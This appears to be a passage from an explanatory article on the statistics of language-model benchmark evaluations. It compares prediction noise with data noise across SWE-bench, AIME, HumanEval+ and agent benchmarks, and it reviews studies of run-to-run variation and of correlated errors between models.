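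The total of 1.9 points is somewhat below the 2.2 that the rule of thumb gives for models that solve half the tasks. Unsolved tasks could explain this, because 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 150 checkpoints. If those tasks have a success chance of zero and the checkpoints average about 50% overall, the adjusted Beta model also gives 1.9 points.

Better checkpoints tended to do worse on 24% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 18% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. These tasks may be faulty, but chance can produce the same pattern among very similar models. Wang warns against blaming individual questions when prediction noise is high.

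Both benchmarks have faulty tasks. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. It had already concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measured software development ability, because of design flaws and contamination (tasks appearing in training data). A standard error doesn't account for these problems. The low data noise shows that the same tasks were hard for the checkpoints, whether or not those tasks were sound.

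These ratios are a poor guide to comparisons between different companies' models, because those models are less alike than checkpoints from related runs. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard can't be used to calculate the ratios for these comparisons, because it has only one answer from each model to each problem.

### When a training curve is good evidence

A training curve plots a model's benchmark score against the number of training steps. Wang uses one to show how much the choice of analysis can change a conclusion. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and each was scored on SWE-bench Verified at points during training. In the ordinary plot, one run stayed ahead throughout.

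Wang then analyzed the same results with the bootstrap in three ways:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, with different resampled questions for each run | The order of the runs often reversed |
| Paired, with the same resampled questions for both runs | z-score of 1.7 |
| Paired, with results averaged over five consecutive checkpoints | z-score of 3.5 |

If the two runs were equally good, chance would produce a z-score beyond 1.7 in either direction about 9% of the time and one beyond 3.5 about 0.05% of the time. Averaging over five checkpoints reduced the prediction noise because it combined five answers to each question. The increase in z-score from 1.7 to 3.5 is close to the theoretical value. If the data standard error is a sixth of the prediction standard error, averaging five independent answers divides the total standard error by about 2.1, which would raise a z-score of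 1.7 to about 3.6.

The averaged comparison measures which run was better over a stretch of training, rather than which of two individual checkpoints is better. This means treating neighboring checkpoints as nearly the same model, which is reasonable if training changes the model little between them.

An ordinary training curve can mislead because every point on it comes from the same questions, so its ups and downs don't show data noise, the variation due to which questions were chosen. If the 500 tasks happen to suit one run, its curve can stay ahead at every step even if the run would do no better on other tasks of the same kind.

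The curve is good evidence when data noise is small enough to ignore. If the data standard error is a sixth of the prediction standard error, as in this example, the total standard error is only about 1.4% larger than the prediction standard error. If the ratio is one half, near the upper end of the typical range for different models on MATH 500, the total is 12% larger. If the data standard error were three times the prediction standard error, the curve alone would underestimate the total by a factor of more than three.

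The same limitation applies to other measures based on changes during training. *Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's noise as its sensitivity to random variation between training steps. It finds that benchmarks with more signal relative to this noise are more reliable for making decisions from small experiments. This measure leaves out what Wang calls data noise, because the questions are the same at every step.

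### The balance in single scores

Data noise doesn't cancel in a single model's score. The project site's table for HumanEval+, which uses the HumanEval problems with stricter tests, covers 49 models. Data noise was larger than prediction noise for 29 of them, smaller for 19 and equal for one. It was larger for all of the 11 most accurate models.

The table below shows examples from several benchmarks, again with standard errors in percentage points. The last column assumes a second model with the same amount of each kind of noise.

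| Benchmark and model | Score | Data noise | Prediction noise | Prediction noise dominates the gap if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Qwen3-14B | 77.6% | 2.9 | 1.4 | r is above 0.77 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | 26.6% | 6.8 | 4.3 | r is above 0.60 |
| Terminal-Bench, Apex agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.2% | 5.1 | 1.7 | r is above 0.89 |
| Terminal-Bench, Droid agent with GPT-5 | 52.5% | 4.6 | 3.2 | r is above 0.52 |

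The Apex agent's high threshold is a reason for caution about agent benchmarks. The agent solved most tasks either nearly every time or hardly ever, so its answers added little noise. Two agents built on the same model may be similar enough for prediction noise to dominate the gap between them, but agents built on different models may not be.

The tables for single models are enough to calculate the prediction noise in a gap, because the two models' prediction variances add. On HumanEval+, Qwen3-14B has 1.4 points of prediction noise and Qwen3-32B has 1.8. If each model answers every question once, the prediction noise in their gap is the square root of 1.4² + 1.8², or 2.3 points, while their average scores over many answers are only 0.3 points apart.

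The data noise in that gap depends on the correlation between the two models' success chances. It would be 4.0 points with no correlation and 1.3 points with a correlation of 0.9. Prediction noise is larger than data noise if the correlation is above about 0.67.

At very low scores, prediction noise is larger than data noise even for a single model. Llama-3.1-8B solved 0.8% of the AIME 2025 questions on average, with 1.6 points of prediction noise and 0.24 points of data noise. When a model has almost no chance of solving any question, its chances can't vary much from question to question, and its rare right answers are mostly luck.

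### Exceptions and limits

The general pattern has a few exceptions besides near-chance guessing on benchmarks such as MMLU. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, two entries from the bug-fixing system SWE-Fixer are outliers. Wang attributes them to a deterministic filter, which the system's developers used instead of drawing another answer from the model. The theory assumes that the two sides of a comparison answer independently, and filtering existing answers breaks that assumption.

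Some Llama models had suspiciously little prediction noise when they ran on vLLM, a program for serving language models. Wang thinks faulty settings are the likely cause. The site's HumanEval+ results support this suspicion. Llama-3.1-8B had no prediction noise in one set of results, with seven attempts at each problem, but 2.4 points of noise in another, with about 1,100 attempts per problem. Anyone who relied on the first set would attribute all the error in the model's score to the choice of questions.

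A distilled model can have more prediction noise than another model with a similar score. On HumanEval+, the DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen-32B scored 62.7% and Gemma 3 4B scored 61.0%, both with a total standard error of 3.8 points. Prediction noise was 3.0 points for the distilled model and 1.4 for Gemma, while data noise was 2.3 points for the distilled model and 3.6 for Gemma.

The study's main findings apply to benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. The method of splitting the variance also works with other numerical scores, but the rule of thumb and the Beta model do not.

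The site's figures also don't account for groups of related questions. Wang notes that SWE-bench and three other benchmarks contain such groups and that correcting for them might widen the error bars. For the checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, the correction is unlikely to change which kind of noise is larger, because the data variance of a gap would have to grow more than seventyfold to match the prediction variance. Miller's correction for the reading test DROP increased the variance of a score only about ninefold. The correction could matter more where the two kinds of noise are closer in size.

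A more serious limitation is that the models are old. The most detailed measurements come from older open models, because researchers could run these themselves and draw hundreds of answers per question. The CRUXEval results include a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Leading models are now far more accurate, which tends to reduce prediction noise, so the ratio measured on MATH 500 may not hold for gaps between them on harder benchmarks.

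## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation

Wang measured prediction noise from how much a model's answers to each question varied. A more direct approach is to run the same evaluation several times and see how much the score changes. Several research groups have done this since 2025, mostly with agents and reasoning models, whose outputs are long enough that an early random choice can affect much of what follows.

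### Ten runs of the same coding agents

The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified has only one answer from each agent to each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the benchmark ten times in each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, at both its recommended temperature and 0 in each. The researchers wrote one scaffold, the minimal nano-agent, themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it in training.

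The standard deviation of the ten scores directly estimates the prediction standard error of one run. The table gives the average score for each configuration, followed by this standard deviation in points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Result at that temperature | Result at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
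| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. This gap grows with the number of runs, and for ten runs it is typically about three standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent typically differ by about 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that an increase from 31% to 33% between single runs could be luck.

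Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation between runs. Standard deviations still ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and were above 1.5 in three of the six configurations. On average they were slightly higher than at the recommended temperatures, but that difference could be chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's average score also fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, drops much too large to be chance.

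### How two runs come apart

Runs of the same agent diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first token to differ between two runs was typically the fifth at a temperature of 1.0 and the 56th at a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth at 0.6 and the 32nd at 0. These positions are usually within the first 1% of a run's full record, which includes tool output.

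In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the "search" run, the model looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the "check" run, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

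At temperature 0, one cause of these differences is the rounding effect that Thinking Machines traced to batch size. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, another version of the paper on rounding in reasoning models mentioned earlier, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much rounding can change a score. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which covered every combination of two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. On the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the set-ups.

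If all 30 answers were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. Temperature 0 therefore left about the most variation that independent answers to 30 questions can produce. These results used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the hardware, so someone who repeats a test on one set-up would probably see less variation. The variation also depends on the number of questions. On MATH 500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.0 point.

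According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that serves language models has begun to use calculations that don't depend on batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that these make matrix multiplication about 20% slower. The results can still differ between types of chip.

Agents' results also vary for reasons outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a request to another service from timing out. Benchmark developers can control some of these conditions. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) restored 23 business applications to the same starting state before each attempt, but agents' results still varied enough that the best of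 three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

### Which tasks change from run to run

The number of tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails differs greatly between evaluations. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the coding model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had chosen a mid-range model because they expected it to be inconsistent.

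*cua-speedrun* (2026) got much steadier results from a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, which it ran five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks never. If only full solutions count, these results imply that one run's score has a prediction standard error of about 1.3 points and a total standard error of 4.7 points. The ratio P/D is about 0.08, so prediction noise would be the larger source of noise in the gap between this model and a similar one only if their chances of success across tasks had a correlation above about 0.92. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional failures on the 42 tasks, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher.

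Rankings can be stable even when scores vary by several points. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs run faster, eight agents each completed three rounds, and the standard deviations of their scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same two agents came first and second in every round, and the same one came last. Agents with closer scores changed places. For example, Grok 4.6 was 2.1 points ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash in the first round and 4.1 points behind it in the third.

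### One task, 52 times

Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides how much the results on each task vary. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task instead. The agent received a working program that predicts whether an airline flight will leave late, and had to improve it. The score was the probability that the finished program ranked a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never saw. The researchers tested three agent programs with each of two models, running each of the six pairings 52 times.

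Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka left out ten runs that broke the task's rules on data use. Among the rest, the typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, while the averages of the six pairings were spread over only 0.0095. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents had written.

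This experiment is like a benchmark with one question. On a benchmark of 100 unrelated tasks with the same spread, the standard deviation of the average would be ten times smaller. A single task also gives no estimate of data noise, because the better pairing here might be the worse one on a different task. Even changing the data within the same task mattered. A larger model led one of the original two by a little less than one standard deviation, but on flights from the following year its lead was 0.44 of a standard deviation, although the standard deviation had halved.

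### Small mathematics contests

Mathematics contests are popular tests of reasoning models, but they have few questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds each. Their benchmarks included AIME 2024, with 30 questions, and AMC 2023, with 40. One more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

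The paper's text gives standard deviations between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores, because a score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In a larger table of results, with ten runs per model, the highest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points. A DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen-1.5B, for example, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

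Variation of this size had made some training methods look better than they were. The developers of the three Open-RS models trained that distilled model further with reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs of each, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the distilled model. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scored 37.0% and also did better on other benchmarks. Repeated runs could therefore distinguish a real improvement from several doubtful ones, at least on these questions.

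### What the spread between runs leaves out

All these experiments kept the questions fixed, so the spread between runs contains no data noise. When answers are scored right or wrong, the average score determines the total noise, so the data noise can be calculated. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, which gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for one run's score. Its runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and subtracting the variances leaves 1.5 points of data noise. The same calculation gives between 1.3 and 1.9 points for all six configurations at their recommended temperatures. Data noise is clearly larger than prediction noise in the three nano-agent configurations and about the same size in the three that used R2E-Gym. An error bar based only on the spread between runs would therefore be much too narrow for a claim about how well one agent fixes software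 bugs in general.

Prediction noise can make up a different share of the total noise in a gap between two agents than in a single agent's score. If two agents each had 1.5 points of prediction noise, as DeepSWE-preview did, the gap between their scores would have 2.1 points of prediction noise. Wang's rule of thumb also gives 2.1 points of total noise for two agents at this level of accuracy, so if the rule held for them, nearly all the noise in the gap would be prediction noise. If each agent instead had 1.1 points, as Devstral-2 did in nano-agent, prediction noise would make up about half of the variance that the rule gives. Repeated runs alone can't show whether the rule applies to a particular pair, because that depends on whether the two agents tend to solve the same tasks.

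Leaving out data noise also matters for how Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret some of their results. One of the models they tested, LIMR, is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further with reinforcement learning. Averaged over ten runs, LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the original model, but on AIME 2025 it scored slightly lower than the original, 7.8% to 8.7%. The researchers interpret results like these as overfitting, meaning that the training helped on the older contest without improving mathematical ability in general. They may be right, but averaging ten runs doesn't reduce data noise, which is large with only 30 questions and could explain part of the contrast.

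### Estimating noise from runs or from questions

The spread between a few run averages is unreliable even as a measure of prediction noise. If the answers to different questions vary independently, the variance of a run's score on a fixed set of N questions is P/N, where P is the prediction variance. There are two ways to estimate this variance from K runs. The run-level method calculates the variance of the K scores. The question-level method, which Wang also uses on real benchmarks, calculates the variance of the K answers to each question, averages it over all questions and divides by N.

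Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions, five answers to each, and a success chance of 0.5 on every question. The run-level estimate had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate. The run-level method uses only the five run scores, and its estimate is typically off by about 70% of the true variance. The question-level method estimates a variance from the five answers to each question and averages the 100 estimates, which reduces the typical error to about 3%.

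The question-level method works best when every question has a success chance of 0.5. For model A on the earlier example benchmark, where most success chances are 0.9 or 0.1, the question-level estimate would have a typical error of about 7%, and the run-level estimate would have about 90 times as much variance.

GPT-6 Astra's five scores in *cua-speedrun* had a standard deviation of 1.79 points, which is exactly the value they would have if its two isolated failures fell in the same run and earned no credit. If the failures had fallen in different runs, the standard deviation would have been 1.10 points. The question-level estimate is 1.26 points in either case, because it doesn't depend on which run each failure fell in.

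Standard deviations estimated from three runs are even less reliable. On MATH 500, Hochlehnert and colleagues list a standard deviation of 0.1 points for L1-Max and 1.9 for STILL-3, although both models came from the same distilled model and their scores are less than two points apart. If a model with STILL-3's average score answered the 500 questions independently, the true standard deviation of its score would be at most 1.5 points, so the listed 1.9 is probably too high by chance.

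Some newer benchmarks use the question-level method. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in scientific research, calculates the variance of repeated scores on each task and uses the sum of these variances to calculate the standard error of the average. Like the spread between runs, this standard error includes only prediction noise.

### Whether answers to different questions vary independently

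The question-level method assumes that chance errors on different questions are independent. If a model tends to get a group of questions all right in some runs and all wrong in others, their chance errors add up instead of averaging out, and the method underestimates the noise in the total score.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested this with small models that answered the same questions 30 to 100 times. For each set of runs, Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across runs, then the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which becomes unusually large when many questions go right and wrong together. In 12 experiments where every answer had its own random seed, no eigenvalue exceeded the limit expected for independent answers. The number of correct answers also varied about as much as independence predicts, with a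 variance 0.61 to 1.09 times the predicted value.

Ali did find shared patterns in three other experiments, where all questions in a run had something in common. In one, every question in a run used the same random seed, and the largest eigenvalue was 10.0, against a limit of 2.7. The sampler used the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favored the letter B favored it throughout the run. Such a run scored higher on questions whose correct answer was B and lower on the others. These effects largely canceled, and the variance of the number correct was 0.83 times the predicted value.

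In the other two experiments, each run used its own set of five worked examples, shown before every question. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in the examples. The variance in its number of correct answers was 1.51 times the predicted variance, so the prediction standard error was about 23% larger than the question-level method gives. An evaluator who draws new examples for each run can avoid this underestimate by drawing them separately for each question.

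The test can miss small groups of related questions. Ali simulated a group of nine questions whose right-or-wrong scores had a correlation of about 0.1, and the test detected it in at most a quarter of cases. But a group that small has little effect on a total score. Among the 173 questions on which Llama-3-8B's answers varied most, it would add only about 4% to the variance of the number correct.

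The models in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and answered short questions. With agents, there are more ways for chance to link results across tasks, because a slow server or a failed connection could affect many tasks in the same run. The SWE-bench results allow a rough check for such links. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. A Beta distribution fitted to the average and either of the other two figures gives a prediction standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points if tasks vary independently. The scores from the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the same calculation gives between 1.1 and 1.2 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 1.1. With only ten runs, this check rules out strong links between tasks but not weak ones.

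### Training the model again

Training also involves random choices, such as the model's initial settings and the order of the training examples, so repeating the training with a different seed produces a different model, while repeating an evaluation tests the same one. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites several studies in which small computational differences alone made training results vary about as much as changing the seed did.

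Retraining can change a model's chances of success on many questions at once, so Wang notes that the formula P/N doesn't hold for training seeds. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan et al., 2024) used the spread between training seeds to measure a benchmark's noise. Wang argues that this is not a statistical standard, because an unlucky seed can make training fail completely and produce a model that is reliably worse.

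Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs should have had a statistically significant gap by chance. The share was above 5% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and below 5% on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the best ending for a short passage.

In older work on image classifiers, errors were closer to independent. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) trained standard networks many times and found that they made approximately independent errors on the test images. Their test-set scores varied noticeably, but their accuracy on the wider population of images varied little.

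A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another has to include retraining noise in the error bar, and sampling more answers from the same two trained models will not reduce that noise. A buyer choosing between two released models can ignore it, because both models are already fixed.

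## Studies of how alike models are, question by question

When the same questions are hard for two models, the gap between their scores contains little data noise. For the checkpoints that Wang studied, the correlation r between two models' chances of success across questions was about 0.98 or 0.99, but most published comparisons involve less closely related models. Evidence about such models comes mainly from research with other aims, such as testing whether one model can catch another's mistakes. Researchers have measured similarity in several ways, and only some of their figures are relevant to r.

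### Three kinds of similarity

The correlation r measures how much the questions that are hard for one model are also hard for another. Estimating it requires repeated answers to each question. Most studies instead use a single answer per question and count how often two models fail on the same one.

Two models sometimes fail the same question by coincidence. In the earlier example of two models with identical success chances, both fail on 32.2% of the questions, whereas they would both fail on 21.2% if their failures were unrelated. Models fail together more often than their accuracy predicts because the same questions are hard for both.

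Models can also give the same wrong answer. If the correct option is C, both models might choose A, or one might choose A and the other D. Both score 0 either way, so which wrong answers they choose doesn't affect the gap or its variance.

### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A measure called error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

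error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The two models with identical success chances agree on 72.4% of questions, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance, so their error consistency is 0.44. The correlation between their scores is also 0.44, since the two measures are always equal when the models are equally accurate.

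*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, versus an expected 62% if their mistakes had been independent. These averages give an error consistency of about 0.6.

Such classifiers normally don't vary their answers, so all the noise in a gap between them is data noise. If two classifiers are equally accurate, the per-image variance of the gap is the share of images on which only one is right. Similarity reduces that share from 38% to 15%, which lowers the standard error of the gap on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from 0.28 to 0.17 points.

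Mania and colleagues studied whether researchers had tested so many classifiers on the same images that the best scores might be due to luck. A standard calculation guaranteed at least a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy, even if researchers tested about 257,000 classifiers. Accounting for the classifiers' similarity raised that number about fourfold, because similar classifiers tend to score too high or too low together.

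Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. They applied it to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend also appeared with other measures of similarity.

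The trend doesn't necessarily mean that r is higher for better models. On true-or-false questions, CAPA equals the error consistency that randomly drawn answers would have on average, so randomness in the answers lowers it. For example, two identical models that give each option a probability of 0.5 on every question have a CAPA of zero. If stronger models are more certain of their answers, as Wang's fitted distributions suggest, CAPA can rise while r stays the same.

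### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared mistakes, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

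When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% of the time on HELM. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The table gives a regression's estimates, in percentage points, of how much this agreement varied with the characteristics of the two models. The last row is calculated from the regression's three accuracy terms.

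| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models of similar size also agreed more. The characteristics in the regression explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models there and 61% on HELM.

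Agreement on wrong answers doesn't determine r. Suppose two models each have a 0.5 chance of success on each question and always choose the same wrong option when they're wrong. Their agreement is 100%, but their success chances don't vary, so pairing removes no noise. Now suppose two models always fail on the same half of the questions and pick a wrong option at random each time. With three wrong options, their agreement is 33%, the same as for unrelated models, but r is 1 and pairing removes all the data noise.

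Agreement on wrong answers supports a conclusion about r only when it is extreme, and 42% or 60% is not enough. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Models that agree this closely almost certainly succeed on the same questions too. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between these two models.

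Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two kinds of shared mistake. They calculate how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one is wrong. This is the rate at which both are wrong when at least one is, multiplied by the rate at which their answers match when both are wrong. Only the first rate affects the variance of a gap. For the two models with identical success chances, the first rate is 0.54, compared with 0.30 if their failures were unrelated.

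The study covered 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question. It also measured how similarly the models wrote in response to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and for the meaning of their responses. The relationship was modest, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.22, but it held for both component rates.

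### Errors in forecasts and estimates

Some tasks have numerical answers, so researchers can correlate the errors directly. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

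These correlations exaggerate the similarity, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each pick a number at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.083. The errors therefore correlate at 0.25/0.333, or 0.75, although the forecasts are unrelated. The three models were much more accurate than random guessing, but their error correlations still can't be used as estimates of r. The accuracy and average bias that Spiro reports imply that the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude's forecasts had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points.

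A study of rough numerical estimates comes closer to measuring r, because it had enough answers to separate the effect of the question from randomness. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too large had an error of 1.

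On any given question, the errors in separate answers from the same model were essentially uncorrelated, as the theory assumes. Across questions, single answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. The 0.91 is also the share of one model's error variance that comes from the data. Dividing 0.59 by 0.91 removes the effect of randomness and gives an r of about 0.65.

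Fortuna and Bertalanič also calculated the correlation between models' average errors directly. It was 0.83, but questions with extremely large or small answers inflated it, and methods less sensitive to those questions gave 0.64 to 0.67. As in the forecasting study, both models' errors are calculated from the same true answer. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which would make their errors correlate. Removing this trend still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, so the trend doesn't explain the correlation by itself.

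### From checkpoints to unrelated models

A correlation between single-answer scores can show how much prediction noise matters in a gap, provided its share of one score's variance is known. For two models with the same variance and the same mix of noise,

prediction share of the gap = prediction share of one score / (1 − correlation between scores)

In the estimation study, prediction noise made up only 0.09 of one model's error variance. Dividing by 1 − 0.59 gives a share of 0.23 when comparing two of these models by their average error, so data noise would still make up about three-quarters of the variance. The models tended to err on the same questions, but this similarity alone was not enough to make prediction noise dominant, because they ran at a temperature of 0.4 and their answers varied little.

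*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives score correlations for 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. With a correlation of 0.46, prediction noise dominates a gap if it makes up more than 27% of each score's variance. With a correlation of 0.38, the threshold is 31%.

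The next table applies the correlations from the mixed benchmarks to a hypothetical 500-question benchmark on which each model scores 50%. It assumes that prediction noise makes up a third of the variance of each score, as it did for Wang's checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Models compared | r | Data noise in the gap | Prediction noise in the gap | Total noise | Data share of variance |
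|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of related runs | 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Same developer | 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 30% |
| Different developers | 0.69 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 38% |
| No correlation | 0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 67% |

Total noise changes little when two models share a developer. Data noise differs much more between pairs of checkpoints and pairs of separately developed models. The last two columns depend on the assumed mix of prediction noise and data noise. If prediction noise were only a fifth of each score's variance, data noise would make up 58% of the variance of the gap between two models from the same developer and 63% for two models from different developers.

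Other studies find that family membership has a modest effect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open models. Errors on false statements correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With another type of classifier, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect in their estimation errors. Ali compared 24 models and adjusted for overall skill and answer-letter preferences. The small excess similarity that remained came mainly from two pairs of near-duplicate models and one small model.

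Published correlations may also use different scales. For 67 models on MATH-500, Chen reports an average correlation of 0.53 between right-or-wrong scores and an average *tetrachoric* correlation of 0.78. A tetrachoric correlation assumes that whether an answer is right or wrong depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed variable is above or below a threshold. It is useful for modeling how often many models fail at once, but using it in place of r in the formula above would overstate the importance of prediction noise.

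### Why models find the same questions hard

Wang's explanation, that models have similar training data and methods, is speculative. A simpler possibility is that some questions are harder for everyone. If this were the main cause, questions that are hard for models should usually be hard for people too.

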